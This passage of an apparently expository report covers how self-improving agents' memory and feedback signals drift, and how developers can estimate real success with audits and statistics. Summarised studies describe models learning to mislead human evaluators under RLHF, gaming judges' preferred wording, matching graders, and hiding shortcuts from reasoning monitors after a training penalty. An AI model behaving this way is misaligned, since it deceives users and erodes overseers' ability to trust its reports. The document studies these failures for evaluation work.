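| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 37.5% | 26.9% | 40.6% |
| Records | 74.0% | 48.0% | 38.5% | 53.5% |
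| Lessons | 73.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 70.2% | 44.5% | 33.3% | 49.3% |
| Records and temporary guidance | 82.7% | 51.2% | 45.8% | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates these results, since every kind of memory beat no memory on average. But adding stored lessons to records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

A narrower test compared discarding the guidance after each task with storing it for later. Discarding it worked better in all four settings. The difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, which scored 54.7% when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. The lower score was slightly worse than the model's score without any memory. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the differences were only 3.3 and 6.7 points.

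These results support discarding lessons, but they don't show that stored lessons do harm by reproducing errors. Old lessons might instead fit new tasks badly or take up space in the prompt. To look for error reproduction directly, Wang and colleagues traced later lessons to the tasks they came from and identified which earlier lessons had been in the prompt during those tasks. They flagged a lesson as harmful if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage points.

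Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Lessons about hard tasks come up mostly on hard tasks, so they get flagged even if their advice is good, and their descendants are mostly about hard tasks too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as an association. They also lack the group sizes needed to judge its precision. A better test would be to give an agent a false lesson, delete it after a few rounds, and compare how often it returns with how often it appears in an agent that never had it.

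Another of their experiments tested the direct effect of incorrect advice. On 30 tasks that involved operating apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no advice, 40% with correct advice and 20% with incorrect advice. Compared with no advice, it completed about five more tasks with correct advice and about one fewer with incorrect advice, though a difference of one task could easily be chance.

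Anti-persistence might not protect the refund agent. It keeps the misleading conversations, and agents seem to follow records more closely than any other part of memory. How it uses those records also depends on past outcomes. Benchmarks supplied the outcomes in the experiments, but the shop has only customers' thanks to go by.

### Harmless work and harmful requests

Even accurate records of harmless work can make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up experience on ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests than before, on all three safety tests.

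On one set of harmful browser tasks, retrieving experience raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behavior from 37% to 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. Longer prompts alone can change a model's behavior, so the researchers also replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38% and 17%, close to the original rates. Retrieving more entries per task also made the agents less safe.

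The likely reason is that memories of completed tasks contain many examples of finishing a task and none of rightly refusing one. In most of the cases that Zhao and colleagues inspected, the stored experience had supplied either a general procedure or a step that was harmless in its original setting, such as lighting a fire. In some cases, including up to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, it had only helped the agent format its output correctly. Part of the increase therefore comes from agents whose formatting errors had previously kept them from doing harm.

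Adding refusals to the memory made the agents safer but also made them refuse some harmless requests. User feedback may make the imbalance worse, since people who ask for something improper rarely thank an agent for declining.

### When memory does worse than none

Song and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a long series of programming tasks. Two existing memory systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, helped at first, but after more tasks the agent did worse with them than with no memory. This happened both when it repeated the first 50 tasks and when it attempted 50 tasks it had never seen. Meanwhile, the memories kept growing, and after 400 tasks one held 270 entries and the other 665.

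Song and colleagues suggest that new entries may crowd out useful older ones, and that the agent may keep retrieving lessons from attempts it wrongly judged successful. They did not test how much each contributed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents with memory still did better than agents without it after 500 training tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol already solves most programming tasks of this kind unaided, so advice may have been less likely to improve its results and more likely to worsen them.

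After 400 tasks, the agent solved 86% of the repeated tasks and 82% of the new ones with the researchers' own system, Hippo. With the other two systems, it solved at most 62% and 60%. Hippo has the agent attempt each task eight times. A judge then separates real successes from failures and lucky successes, and a language model compares the attempts to write one lesson. Before storing the lesson, Hippo checks it against similar lessons already in memory.

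Retrying a task is a strong alternative to giving an agent memory. On four of the WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. Song and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent has to beat such retries under the same conditions before anyone credits its memory. On the same sites, Hippo succeeded in 71.8% of single attempts, a large gain over 64.3%, but it also used eight attempts per task to build its memory. A fair comparison would use the share of tasks each agent solved at least once in eight attempts.

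Live users rarely allow several attempts at the same task, and retries help only if someone can tell which attempt worked. Unlike retries, memory lets later users benefit from work on earlier tasks.

Hippo also had better feedback on WebArena than most deployed agents get, since its judge saw the official answers. One of its lessons shows how such feedback can teach an agent to match the grader. The agent had to report how much a customer had spent on home decorations on a certain day. Without memory, it answered $260.69 in all eight attempts and failed each time. A lesson from an earlier task advised adding a share of the shipping cost. With that lesson in memory, the agent answered $265.69 and passed all eight times. A customer who wanted only the price of the goods would have preferred the first answer.

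### Loops within a single session

A similar loop can occur within one conversation, where the text so far serves as the memory. In an early example, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 grade college application essays, rewrite them in response to its own comments, and repeat this five times. Its grades rose well above those of human graders, who marked the last version down. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave grades close to the human ones.

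When the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the shared history, the gap between the judge's grades and the humans' grades was no longer significant, so the problem came from sharing that history and not simply from using a language model as the judge. GPT-4 inflated its grades less than GPT-3.5 did.

Pan and colleagues also describe a study from the same year by a different team, led by another researcher named Pan. In it, a model kept rewriting tweets to get more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets became more toxic. Neither experiment changed any weights or stored anything for later sessions.

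Agents can also get stuck on an action that has just failed. When a tool call fails, the usual practice is to add the call and its error message to the conversation and let the model continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how this changes the probability that a model writes the same call, using six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

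Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate its effect from that of the call. The text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the increase. The models were mostly copying text already in their context, much as agents with a memory copy stored work.

This explains why some obvious fixes failed. Telling the models not to repeat a failed call didn't help. Deleting the failed call from the conversation made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, and after that, the models' most likely output was almost never an exact repeat.

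The evidence covers only small models, not the much larger ones that run most commercial agents. After a failure, three SmolLM2 models would have repeated the exact call in 27% to 43% of cases, while the other three models would have done so in 3% or fewer. Within a family, the effect was weaker in larger models. Gumaan extended this trend to estimate the size at which the effect would disappear, but the estimate ranged from 20 to 79 billion parameters depending on which model was left out, and Gumaan warns against relying on it.

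### What makes memory helpful

Memory often improves agents considerably. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, storing only correct work more than doubled the health-records agent's success rate. Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a standard set of programming tasks from 81.5% to 88.5%.

Verified outcomes probably matter most, both for adding entries and for deleting them. Xiong and colleagues removed entries that had led to poor results when the agent used them. When they checked results against the right answer, the removals raised success by 3.8 points on health records, 0.9 in driving and 4.3 on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, success rose by 0.7 points on health records but fell by 3.0 in driving and 7.6 on network attacks. An unreliable judge can therefore do harm both by letting bad entries in and by throwing good ones out. For the refund agent,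 a reliable check would be to look up the payment before storing anything.

An agent can know that an attempt failed without knowing why. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learned only from their failures and never saw the official results. In 20% to 44% of the updates the researchers reviewed, depending on the model and task, the agent treated something that had contributed to the failure as good practice. The agents' lessons helped them solve some of the same tasks on a second try but rarely helped with new ones.

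After Zhao and colleagues removed the false lessons by keeping only entries that people had verified, in four of five settings the agents still did no better on new tasks than agents without memory. Learning from successful attempts helped more. A successful attempt shows a whole procedure that works, while even a true lesson can be too closely tied to the task it came from.

Keeping the source records lets a developer check a lesson against what happened, which is useful because models often leave out the conditions under which a lesson applies. In one case from the same study, "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". If the system also logs which lessons were in the prompt during each task, a developer who deletes a false lesson can find the records and later lessons it may have influenced.

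Expiry keeps a memory small but doesn't target mistakes. Xiong and colleagues deleted entries that the agents had rarely retrieved. When the entries had been verified, this shrank the memories by 60% to 83%, and no agent lost more than 1.5 points. But this rule would keep the refund lesson, because the agent retrieves it for every refund. Requiring every lesson to pass a new check after a set time would be more likely to catch it.

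Consolidating lessons, which means merging duplicates and resolving conflicts, helps if the system does it carefully. After 400 programming tasks, Hippo solved seven more of the 50 repeated tasks and eight more of the 50 new ones than a version that only added lessons. On WebArena, the gain was smaller, from 70.1% to 72.9%. Hippo replaces an outdated entry with a new one that specifies when the advice applies, and leaves unrelated entries alone. When Song and colleagues let the model repeatedly rewrite and merge existing entries, success fell to 54.6%, about ten points below the same agent with no memory.

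## How does a signal drift, and how can real success be estimated from it?

A developer can calculate the real success rate from a signal's approval rate if they know what share of successes and what share of failures the signal approves. This makes even a poor signal useful. But both shares can change, for example after an update to the agent.

Reward-signal drift is a change over time in the true approval rate t or the false approval rate f. The approval rate on a dashboard, a = s·t + (1 − s)·f, also moves when the success rate s changes. If the approval rate falls from 60% to 52%, the agent may have got worse, or its users may have become stricter.

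A change in the mix of tasks can also look like drift. Suppose users approve 10% of failures on coding tasks and 50% of failures in personal advice. If advice grows from a fifth of all failures to half, the overall false approval rate rises from 18% to 30%, even though users judge each kind of task as they did before. Calculating a separate rate for each kind of task would show that neither rate had changed. A changing mix may also explain part of the rise in troubling conversations among the conversations Claude's users rated.

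### New users and higher expectations

If a company sells a spreadsheet agent first to accountants and later to shop owners, who catch fewer errors, the false approval rate rises even though the agent has not changed.

The same users can also become harder to please. Suppose an agent succeeds on 62.5% of tasks, and users approve 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. A year later they approve only 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Approval falls from 60% to 52%, and a developer who still assumed the old rates would wrongly conclude that success had fallen by ten points.

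*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looks for rising standards in 1,260,967 public votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The voters didn't know which models they were judging, so a model's reputation could not sway them. The paper concludes that people became pickier. Earlier research on online ratings explains falling ratings differently, by a change in who is rating. Distinguishing between these explanations requires following the same raters over time.

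When people know which model they are rating, its reputation also affects the ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the description people read before using a model changed how they worked with it and what they thought of it, but not how well they did the task. An enthusiastic product launch could therefore raise ratings for a while even if the agent hasn't changed.

### A new judge or a new prompt

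Developers regularly replace judge models, and a new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, though many expect it to be stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored a fixed pool of machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. In a smaller test of commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

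The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so a developer who read only its comments might not have suspected a fault. When this judge replaced the old one, 59% of the top-ranked proposals changed. About 45% changed even when the same version scored the proposals twice, so most of the 59% was ordinary noise.

Gemma's change was probably an improvement, because a judge that scores weak work lower and strong work higher has a lower false approval rate and a higher true approval rate. The old rates would still be wrong for the changed judge. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge on a few dozen items of known quality, which takes about 200 calls, before relying on its scores.

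A judge behind a commercial service can also change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-graded answers and having the current judge regrade them at regular intervals. Since the answers stay the same, the judge must have changed if their scores do.

Li tested this on 60 simulated streams of 1,200 assistant replies, switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300. With 200 fixed answers and one regrading for every five replies, the method detected the switch in all 60 streams. With 50 fixed answers and one regrading for every 20 replies, it detected the switch in only four. Too few regradings can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li made the judge much harsher, the method with the sparser schedule attributed the lower scores to the agent in 48 of 60 streams.

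Checking too often causes a different error, because a standard test's 5% false alarm rate holds only for a single look at the data. When Li repeated such a test after every new observation, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the judge hasn't changed. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the winnings ever reach ten times the original stake is at most 10%. A developer who raises an alarm only at that point can check as often as she likes and still have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm.

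*PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge that never changes can still come to agree less with people when users behave differently, a company changes its policies or new kinds of case arrive. Rewriting the judge's prompt may restore agreement, but a revision that fixes known errors can introduce new ones on cases the judge used to handle well.

### Graders who revise their criteria

People also change their standards while they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that builds automatic checks from a person's grades. Most graded a model's attempts to find well-known names in tweets and describe each in a sentence. As the practitioners saw more outputs, they redefined some criteria and added others, a pattern the paper calls criteria drift. One participant discovered rules that were not in the model's instructions,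 and several wanted to change earlier grades.

The later criteria may well be better, because the graders have seen more ways to fail. But if the first hundred sessions are graded by different criteria from the last hundred, a change in the success rate may come only from the change in criteria. To check for this, a developer can mix some old sessions into each new batch without telling the graders, and see whether those sessions get the same grades again.

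### Failures that become more convincing

Training on approval can itself raise the false approval rate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human judgement. People then checked outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

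| Task and source of reward | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly improved. Harder questions can't explain the rise in false approval, because Wen and colleagues compared only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators didn't put in less effort after training either, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the model's errors misled people far less often.

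Automated judges show the same pattern. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20% and its false approval rate rose from 65% to 91%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it got most problems right and had far fewer wrong answers to approve, so approval exceeded accuracy by only about nine points. With a Gemma model, the effect appeared in only three of five training runs.

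*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it adopted wording that its judge preferred. Nothing in the agent's earlier history had suggested that wording.

Li's fixed answers would not reveal this kind of drift. They were produced before the update, so their scores stay the same even if the new version writes false reports that the judge readily approves.

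### Correcting the approval rate

Rearranging the formula for the approval rate gives the success rate:

s = (a − f) / (t − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for automated judges.

Suppose an audit, in which people check the real results of some sessions, finds a true approval rate of 90% and a false approval rate of 10%. If the signal approves 60% of all sessions, the success rate is

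(60 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 62.5%.

After an update, approval rises to 70%. With the old rates, the formula gives (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 75%, a gain of 12.5 points. But a fresh audit finds that the false approval rate has risen to 40%, while the true approval rate is still 90%. The success rate is therefore

(70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 60%.

Using the old rates made a small loss look like a large gain. The error would be even greater for Zhou's model, since the rates from before training would give an estimated accuracy of about 90% after training, instead of 20%.

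Dividing by t − f also magnifies any error in the approval rate. When t is 90% and f is 40%, a one-point error shifts the estimate by two points. After training, Zhou's judge approved right answers only about six points more often than wrong ones, so the same error would shift the estimate by about 17 points. With a signal this weak, the formula isn't useful even after a fresh audit, so the developer would do better to ignore the signal and use the success rate measured in the audit.

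Using rates measured on another model is just as risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts and 33 points lower (95% interval: 19 to 49) after both models' scores were corrected with the same rates.

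The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, so no single pair of rates fitted both models. The old and new versions of an agent are also two different models, and a developer who reuses the old version's rates assumes that one pair fits both.

### Running an audit

The auditor should sample at random from all sessions, including unrated ones, because choosing only sessions with complaints would miss failures that users didn't notice. The person checking a session shouldn't see its rating or the judge's verdict, or rely on the agent's own report of the result. They also need enough time to find the errors, which Wen and colleagues' evaluators didn't have.

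A language model can sometimes do the checking if it has to work out the answer first. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recalculate each answer still approved 72% of the wrong ones. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it approved 1.2%. This works only for tasks with a definite answer that the judge can find. On programming problems, the smallest judge overestimated success even more when it had to write its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

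The auditor also has to decide what counts as success. When Wu and colleagues fed financial agents false data, the ranking metric looked normal. But it fell to 51–74% of its value with clean data once Wu and colleagues gave no credit for products too risky for the user.

Audited sessions are no longer a reliable check on the judge if the developer also uses them to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that a tuning process given ten cases fitted those cases rather than human judgement in general.

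An audit of 400 sessions measures the success rate to within about five points. The false approval rate is harder to measure because it is estimated only from the failures. If the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, 400 sessions contain about 40 failures, and a false approval rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

The auditor can find more failures by oversampling the sessions that the signal rejected, but she then has to weight the results. Suppose she checks 200 approved and 200 rejected sessions from the updated agent in the example. She would expect about 46 failures among the approved sessions and 160 among the rejected ones, so the unweighted false approval rate would be 46/206, or 22%. But approved sessions make up 70% of all sessions and only half of her sample. Approved failures are therefore 0.7 × 46/200 = 16% of all sessions, rejected failures are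 0.3 × 160/200 = 24%, and the weighted false approval rate is 16/40, or 40%.

The error bars on a corrected estimate must include the uncertainty in both approval rates. Let n be the number of sessions behind the approval rate, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of successes and failures in the audit. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of s is

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − s)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + s²·t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)².

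The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Suppose the updated agent handled 100,000 sessions and the developer audited 400 of them, finding 240 successes and 160 failures. The margin on the 70% approval rate is 0.3 points, but the margin on the 60% success rate is 7.6 points, nearly all of it from the audit. The drop from 62.5% to 60% could therefore be chance, but 75% is outside the margin. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true success rate.

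The developer should repeat the audit after every update, since any update can change how convincing the agent's failures are. Cursor can release several versions of Composer a day, so it couldn't audit 400 sessions for each. It could check a few sessions from every version and pool the results, but it would then take longer to notice a change.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes regular checks on an LLM judge that screens recommendation explanations. Each week, people grade about 300 explanations, including some that the judge rejected. The developers measure how often the judge and each human rater match the majority verdict, and retune the judge if its rate falls more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. The threshold drops when the raters' rates vary more. If their average is 90%, the judge must reach 82% when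 the standard deviation is 4 points, but only 70% when it is 10.

### Combining the audit with the signal

A random audit can estimate the success rate without using the signal. In the example, that estimate has a margin of 4.8 points, compared with 7.6 points for the correction formula. The formula's margin is wider because it uses the audit only to estimate the two approval rates and leaves out how many of the audited sessions succeeded.

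Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. In its basic form,

success = approval in all sessions + (success in the audit − approval in the audit).

Suppose the agent succeeded in 58% of the audited sessions and the signal approved 68% of them. The signal overstates success by ten points in the audit, so the method subtracts ten points from the overall approval rate of 70% and gets 60%. A later version, called PPI++, lets the data decide how much to rely on the signal:

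success = success in the audit + λ × (approval in all sessions − approval in the audit).

With λ = 1 this is the basic form, and with λ = 0 it ignores the signal. The method uses the λ that gives the smallest variance, here about 0.57, so the estimate is 58% + 0.57 × 2 points, or about 59%. If the signal is uninformative, λ falls to zero and the estimate comes from the audit alone.

The table shows the 95% margins for the example, with 400 audited sessions out of 100,000.

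| Method | Before the update (f = 10%) | After the update (f = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±3.7 points | ±7.6 points |
| Audit alone | ±4.7 points | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.9 points | ±4.1 points |

Before the update, combining the signal with the 400 checks gives an estimate about as precise as 1,070 checks would give without it. After the update, the combined estimate is only about as precise as one from 560 checks alone.

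Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. None was accurate enough for the correction formula to give a better estimate than the human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which prediction-powered methods are more precise than the correction formula.

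The correction formula is more accurate than the basic prediction-powered method when the audit is old and only the success rate has changed. Suppose success falls from 62.5% to 40% while the approval rates stay at 90% and 10%. Overall approval is then 42%, and the formula correctly gives 40%. The basic prediction-powered method adds the 2.5 points by which approval understated success in the old audit, and gets 44.5%. Neither method is reliable if the false approval rate has changed since the audit. For the updated agent, whose real success rate is 60%, the formula gives 75% and the prediction-powered method gives 72.5%.

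PPI++ isn't fully reliable even with labels from the right model. In Fiedler's biology test it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's accuracy for each model separately, and making weaker claims when that accuracy is low or differs between models.

A developer who can't measure the rates well may still be able to put bounds on them. If she knows only that the updated agent's false approval rate is between 10% and 40%, and that its true approval rate is 90%, she can infer that its success rate is between 60% and 75%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds bounds on the judge's errors into the statistical estimate.

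### When few users leave ratings

All these methods assume that the signal covers every session, but ratings don't. Suppose users rate 3% of sessions and 80% of those ratings are positive. Positive ratings then cover 2.4% of all sessions, and nothing is known about the other 97%. If every silent user was dissatisfied, the overall rate is 2.4%. If every silent user was satisfied, it is 99.4%. In general, with a response rate r and a positive share p among the ratings, the overall rate is between

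r·p and r·p + (1 − r).

The gap between these bounds is 1 − r, here 97 points. Collecting ten times as many sessions would not narrow it if users still rated only 3% of them, but a higher response rate would. If the developer picks a small random sample of users and persuades 60% of them to answer, and 80% of the answers are positive, the bounds are 48% and 88%, apart from sampling error. These bounds apply to satisfaction, so a user who is satisfied with a failed task still counts as positive.

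Further assumptions narrow the range. If satisfied users are k times as likely to leave a rating as dissatisfied ones, the odds that a user is satisfied are the odds that a rating is positive, divided by k. If 80% of ratings are positive, the odds of a positive rating are 4 to 1. If k is between one half and two, between 67% and 89% of users are satisfied. If k could be anywhere from one tenth to ten, the range is 29% to 98%.

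### Weighting the records that exist

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for missing records by giving more weight to logged records that were unlikely to appear. A record that had probability p of entering the log counts 1/p times. Survey statisticians have long used such weights, and Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel applied them to search clicks in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2017).

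People click on the top search results partly because they look there first. If users look at the fifth result only a fifth as often as the first, a click on it counts five times as much. Joachims and colleagues estimated how often users look at each position by swapping results between positions and comparing the clicks.

The same weighting would correct the estimate in the earlier example of 1,000 plain replies, in which users rated 5% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Counting each of the 35 rated successes 20 times gives 700, and counting each of the 90 rated failures 3.3 times gives 300, which recovers the true success rate of 70%. But the developer has to know that users rate successes and failures at different rates, and she can learn this only by checking results. Weights based on information in the log, such as the topic, may help little, as Morandi and Viswanathan found.

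The method can also estimate how well a different behaviour would have done. For a behaviour b, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ Rᵢ / P(b | xᵢ),

where N is the number of all tasks, Rᵢ is the rating, P(b | xᵢ) is the probability that the agent would use b on that kind of task, and the sum covers the tasks on which it did. In the earlier comparison of quick and checked answers, the agent checked 20% of its answers on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones. The 190 checked successes on easy tasks count five times each, and the 440 on hard tasks count 1.25 times each. That makes 1,500 successes in 2,000 tasks, or 75%, which matches the result of adjusting for difficulty.

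Like that adjustment, weighting fails if the agent never tried the behaviour on one kind of task. If it had never checked an answer on an easy task, the sum would contain only hard tasks, and the estimate would be 550/2,000, or 27.5%. Dividing by the total weight instead of by N gives 55%, which looks plausible but applies only to hard tasks.

Rare behaviours are nearly as bad. If the agent had checked one easy task in 1,000, that rating would count 1,000 times, and the estimate would be 77.5% if the answer was right or 27.5% if it was wrong. Developers often cap such weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

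The problem is severe for a language model's full replies, because a reply's weight is its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one, and each probability is a product over all the reply's tokens. If the new version makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. The method therefore suits a few recorded choices, such as whether to check an answer, much better than whole conversations. If the agent learns a new way to hide a failed refund from an update, the old log contains no examples to weight, and the developer can measure the effect only by running the new version, for instance in a randomised test.

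## How can one tell whether an update improved the agent?

Even if an audit shows that an agent succeeds more often after an update, the update may not be the cause. The tasks may have become easier, or the developer may have tried many updates and kept the one that scored best by chance. To tell whether the update helped, the developer has to estimate how often the agent would have succeeded over the same period without it.

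### Lucky prompts and bad weeks

Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts for an agent and tests each on 200 rated sessions. All 20 have a true approval rate of 70%. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 3.2 points,

and the highest of 20 such results is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The best prompt will therefore appear to score about 76%, although it is no better than the others. There is also a 40% chance that at least one prompt beats 70% by enough to pass an ordinary significance test.

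If the prompts really differ, the winner is probably better than average, but by less than its score suggests. For example, if the true rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 77%, but the prompt with that score will have a true rate of about 72%. To correct for this, one can test the winner again on new sessions and use only the second result.

The timing of an update can mislead in a similar way. Suppose weekly approval averages 70% and varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a team rewrites the prompt whenever approval falls below 67%. Even if the new prompt has no effect, the weeks that trigger a rewrite will average about 66% and the weeks after them 70%, and approval will rise the following week 97% of the time.

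An agent changed after an unusually bad week will usually look better the next week, even if the change did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect is weaker, but still present, if bad spells tend to last. If the team had left some users on the old prompt, those users' approval would have recovered too.

### Running both versions at once

A randomised test of two versions guards against several false explanations, provided that it has the right parts.

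| Part of the test | False explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of users or tasks | The new version got easier tasks or more generous users |
| A frozen earlier version running alongside | Tasks, users or the judge changed over time |
| An outcome that was not part of the reward | The new version got better only at earning the reward |
| A long follow-up | The new version's failures take longer to surface |
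| A stopping rule set in advance | The developer stopped the test at a lucky moment |

Assigning whole users is safer than assigning single tasks if the agent remembers its users or changes their habits, as with the programmer who stopped reading edits carefully. The drawback is that sessions from the same user tend to resemble each other. If each user has m sessions and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

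1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 10,000 sessions are worth only about 5,300 independent ones.

The earlier version, including its weights, prompt, tools and memory, has to stay the same throughout the test. If both versions write to a shared memory, the old one can learn from the new one's entries.

Comparing each update only with its predecessor can miss a slow decline. If an agent gets four updates a day and each lowers its success rate by 0.05 percentage points, it loses six points in 30 days. With a success rate around 80%, a margin of error of 0.05 points would take about five million checked sessions of each version. A margin of six points takes only about 350, so a developer can find the decline by keeping a month-old version running for a few users.

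The length of the follow-up matters most when an update changes how visible failures are. Suppose two versions of the shop's agent each fail on 20 of 100 refunds. The old version reports 12 failures immediately, and customers discover the other 8 weeks later. The new version reports only 4 immediately. After one day, the new version appears to have failed 4 times and the old one 12 times. After two months, both have 20 known failures. Records of how long earlier failures took to surface can help evaluators choose a follow-up length, but an update can also make failures surface later than before.

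A developer who checks the results at ten evenly spaced times and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of finding a difference between two identical versions, instead of the intended 5%. She can avoid this by fixing the sample size and analysis date in advance, or by using a method designed for repeated checks, such as the betting approach that Li used for judges.

### What randomisation cannot fix

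A randomised test that measures approval shows only whether the update changed approval. In the earlier audit example, an update raised approval from 60% to 70% while success fell from 62.5% to 60%. With 100,000 sessions of each version, a randomised test would estimate the rise in approval at 10 percentage points, give or take 0.4. More sessions would make that estimate more precise, but the developer would still wrongly conclude that the update had improved the agent. The A/B tests of GPT-4o and Composer had this weakness because they relied largely on user reactions like those that the training rewarded.

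A check by a program can mislead in the same way if it also supplies the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which unit tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20.

A mistake at Google shows how an outcome can stop being informative once it affects the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

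During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

A developer who counted only open mentions of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement, and random assignment would not have prevented this mistake. In a comparable Google run, the training procedure no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

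### Control updates

A randomised test compares an update with no update, so it can't show which part of the update helped. For example, training gives the model practice with the format of the tasks, which might raise its score even if the feedback contained no information.

A control update repeats the same procedure with feedback that doesn't depend on how good the work was. The simplest way to get such feedback is to shuffle the real ratings among the sessions, which keeps the share of good ratings the same. Suppose the frozen version succeeds on 60% of tasks, a version trained on shuffled ratings on 64%, and a version trained on the real ratings on 66%. The update raised the success rate by six points, but the information in the real ratings seems to account for only two of them.

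Shuffling all the ratings also breaks their link with task difficulty. If the developer shuffles only within each kind of task, easy tasks keep their better ratings, and the comparison isolates what the agent learned from differences in its own work. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so one control run is rarely enough.

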